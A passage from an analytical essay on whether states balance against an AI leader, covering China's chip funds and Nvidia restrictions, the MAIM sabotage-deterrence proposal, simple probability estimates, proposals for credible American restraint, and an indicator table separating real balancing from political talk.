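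Chinese open-weight models offer a cheaper way to reduce dependence. Singapore's national AI program switched in 2025 from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its Southeast Asian language model, although Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. These models have improved since June with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on a ministry's own servers. But those servers usually contain American chips, for which Singapore has needed licenses since November, and a Chinese company could decide not to publish its next model. A government that uses both countries' technology is hedging, which makes it harder to coerce but does not weaken the leading state.

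Kerry compares all this with 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. Angela Merkel called for a European internet, and companies looked for European suppliers. The anger had lasting legal effects, as Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Yet 13 years later the EU still gets 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside. That record is a good reason to expect Europe to change its laws more than it builds its own hardware after June 2026, unless Washington repeats the cutoff.

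### China does it alone

China fits the theory much better than the allies do. Layne wrote in 2006 that China was already prebalancing, by catching up economically before it took on the United States militarily. In 2014 it set up a national fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund with 204 billion in 2019 and a third with 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024, more than the first two together. The first fund came eight years before the American chip controls, so the controls can't have caused the policy, although they probably made it more urgent.

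China's restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips are better evidence of balancing than the size of the funds, because a country might subsidize chips just to get rich. With the restrictions, Beijing accepted slower AI progress in return for less dependence on the United States, which a state that only wanted growth would not have done.

The Pentagon estimates that China has also enlarged its nuclear arsenal, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China had many reasons for this besides AI, but a larger arsenal would help protect it in Aschenbrenner's scenario, because the leader in AI would have to find and stop more warheads.

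Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but fear that American talk of winning could change that. If they are right, China is balancing against American leverage in general, and most of its response to a bid for dominance is still to come.

### Balancing takes years, and a lead may last months

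Even determined states balance slowly. Germany united in 1871, and France and Russia completed their alliance against it only in 1894. NATO was founded almost four years after the Second World War ended. The EU's data centers would take most of a decade, and China's chip industry has been catching up since at least 2014. If a state could win a lasting advantage with a few months' lead in AI, responses this slow would come too late.

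This is a serious objection to the view that new coalitions would contain a sudden lead. It is weaker against the balancing states have already done, because China and Russia have nuclear weapons, submarines and intelligence services today that the leader would have to overcome first. The objection is decisive only if AI also makes it possible to disarm a nuclear power within a few months, which hacking and espionage alone would probably not do.

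Rivals might also use sabotage, which is faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A threatened state would start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Each power would know that the others could do this, so none would try for dominance. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already exists between the AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on how far attacks may escalate and by keeping data centers away from cities.

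For sabotage to replace slow balancing, the rival has to know when to act. Companies train new models all the time, and most of those are products. Suppose that one suspicious project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's intelligence service raises the alarm for 80 percent of real bids and 20 percent of harmless projects. The chance that an alarm is right is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent,

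so more than two-thirds of the attacks would hit ordinary commercial work. A cautious rival would wait for better evidence and might then act too late.

History only moderately supports the idea that a state would openly attack a rival's AI program. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered acting against China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did. A Chinese missile strike on an American data center would be far more dangerous for China than any of those attacks would have been for the attacker. Covert hacking is much more plausible, because China could deny it and stop, but it would probably delay an alert leader in AI by only weeks.

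Sabotage is better at deterring the leader than at stopping one that has decided to go ahead. It also carries risks for everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of falling behind can make states quick to strike in a crisis, and that a hidden cyberattack could leave both sides believing they would win a war.

### Could the leader promise not to use its lead?

In Walt's theory, the leading state can also avoid being balanced against by looking less threatening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI enabled it to. An insincere promise is easy to make, so they look for signals that a state planning such an attack would be unlikely to send, and for measures that would make the attack difficult or impossible.

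One kind of costly signal is a public commitment with a heavy penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest find that a very large lead undermines such commitments in two ways. First, the penalty has to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance. Otherwise, that government could feign restraint until it had the power and then break its word. A loss of reputation might matter little to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Second, governments change. If each new administration had a 10 percent chance of wanting to exploit the advantage, the chance that five in a row would not is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

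Their case for trying anyway is that rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would use it to destroy other states. Suppose that a rival puts these chances at 30, 50 and 20 percent. It then sees a

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 percent

chance of losing its independence. If a preventive attack carries a 2 percent risk of an equally terrible war, the rival has a reason to attack. Reassurance that cuts the last figure from 20 to 10 percent lowers the danger to 1.5 percent, and the reason disappears. If the rival were certain of the first two, the danger would start at 20 percent, and reassurance would have to cut it tenfold. Reassurance is therefore most useful early, while the lead is in doubt, and governments feel least need of it then.

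Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and building hardware that rules out certain capabilities. A rival would still have to verify that the United States had no second model without those limits. Verifying this is probably harder than designing the limits, because neither government lets the other search its secret laboratories.

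The US government's June order probably made American promises less believable. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power, although a private company had built it. The June order gave the government control, within hours, over who could use a private company's best model, and the government reversed it 18 days later. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the company's intentions matter little and that the government's intentions can change within a month.

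### How to tell balancing from talk

Politicians who want money for a national AI company have a reason to talk about dependence whether or not their governments intend to reduce it. Balancing requires sacrifices, so the useful evidence of it is the sacrifices a state makes while it can still buy the leader's products.

| What to look at | Balancing | Talk, hedging or bandwagoning | Evidence in 2026 |
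|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A legislature votes funds for named years | A target with no financing | China has paid in its chip funds; the EU had a target |
| Purchases | The state buys a worse or dearer system at home | It buys at home only when cut off | China limits Nvidia purchases; some European agencies have dropped Microsoft |
| Timing | Spending rises after the leader's action and stays up when access returns | Old plans with a new justification | The EU package came before the June order |
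| Cooperation | States share computing power and can't easily withdraw it | Joint statements | Lagodinsky's consortium was a proposal |
| Dealings with the leader | The state withholds something the leader needs | It asks for an exemption or joins the leader's alliance | China has restricted rare earths; India joined Pax Silica |

Purchases are the hardest of these to fake. A ministry that chooses Mistral over a better American model gets slower or poorer work every day, and no ministry would accept that for long just to make a speech convincing. The European proposal to reserve about a tenth of cloud contracts provides a figure to track. If member states raised that share to a third while Fable was freely available, they would be buying protection they didn't need at the time, which would be much stronger evidence of balancing than anything their politicians said in June.
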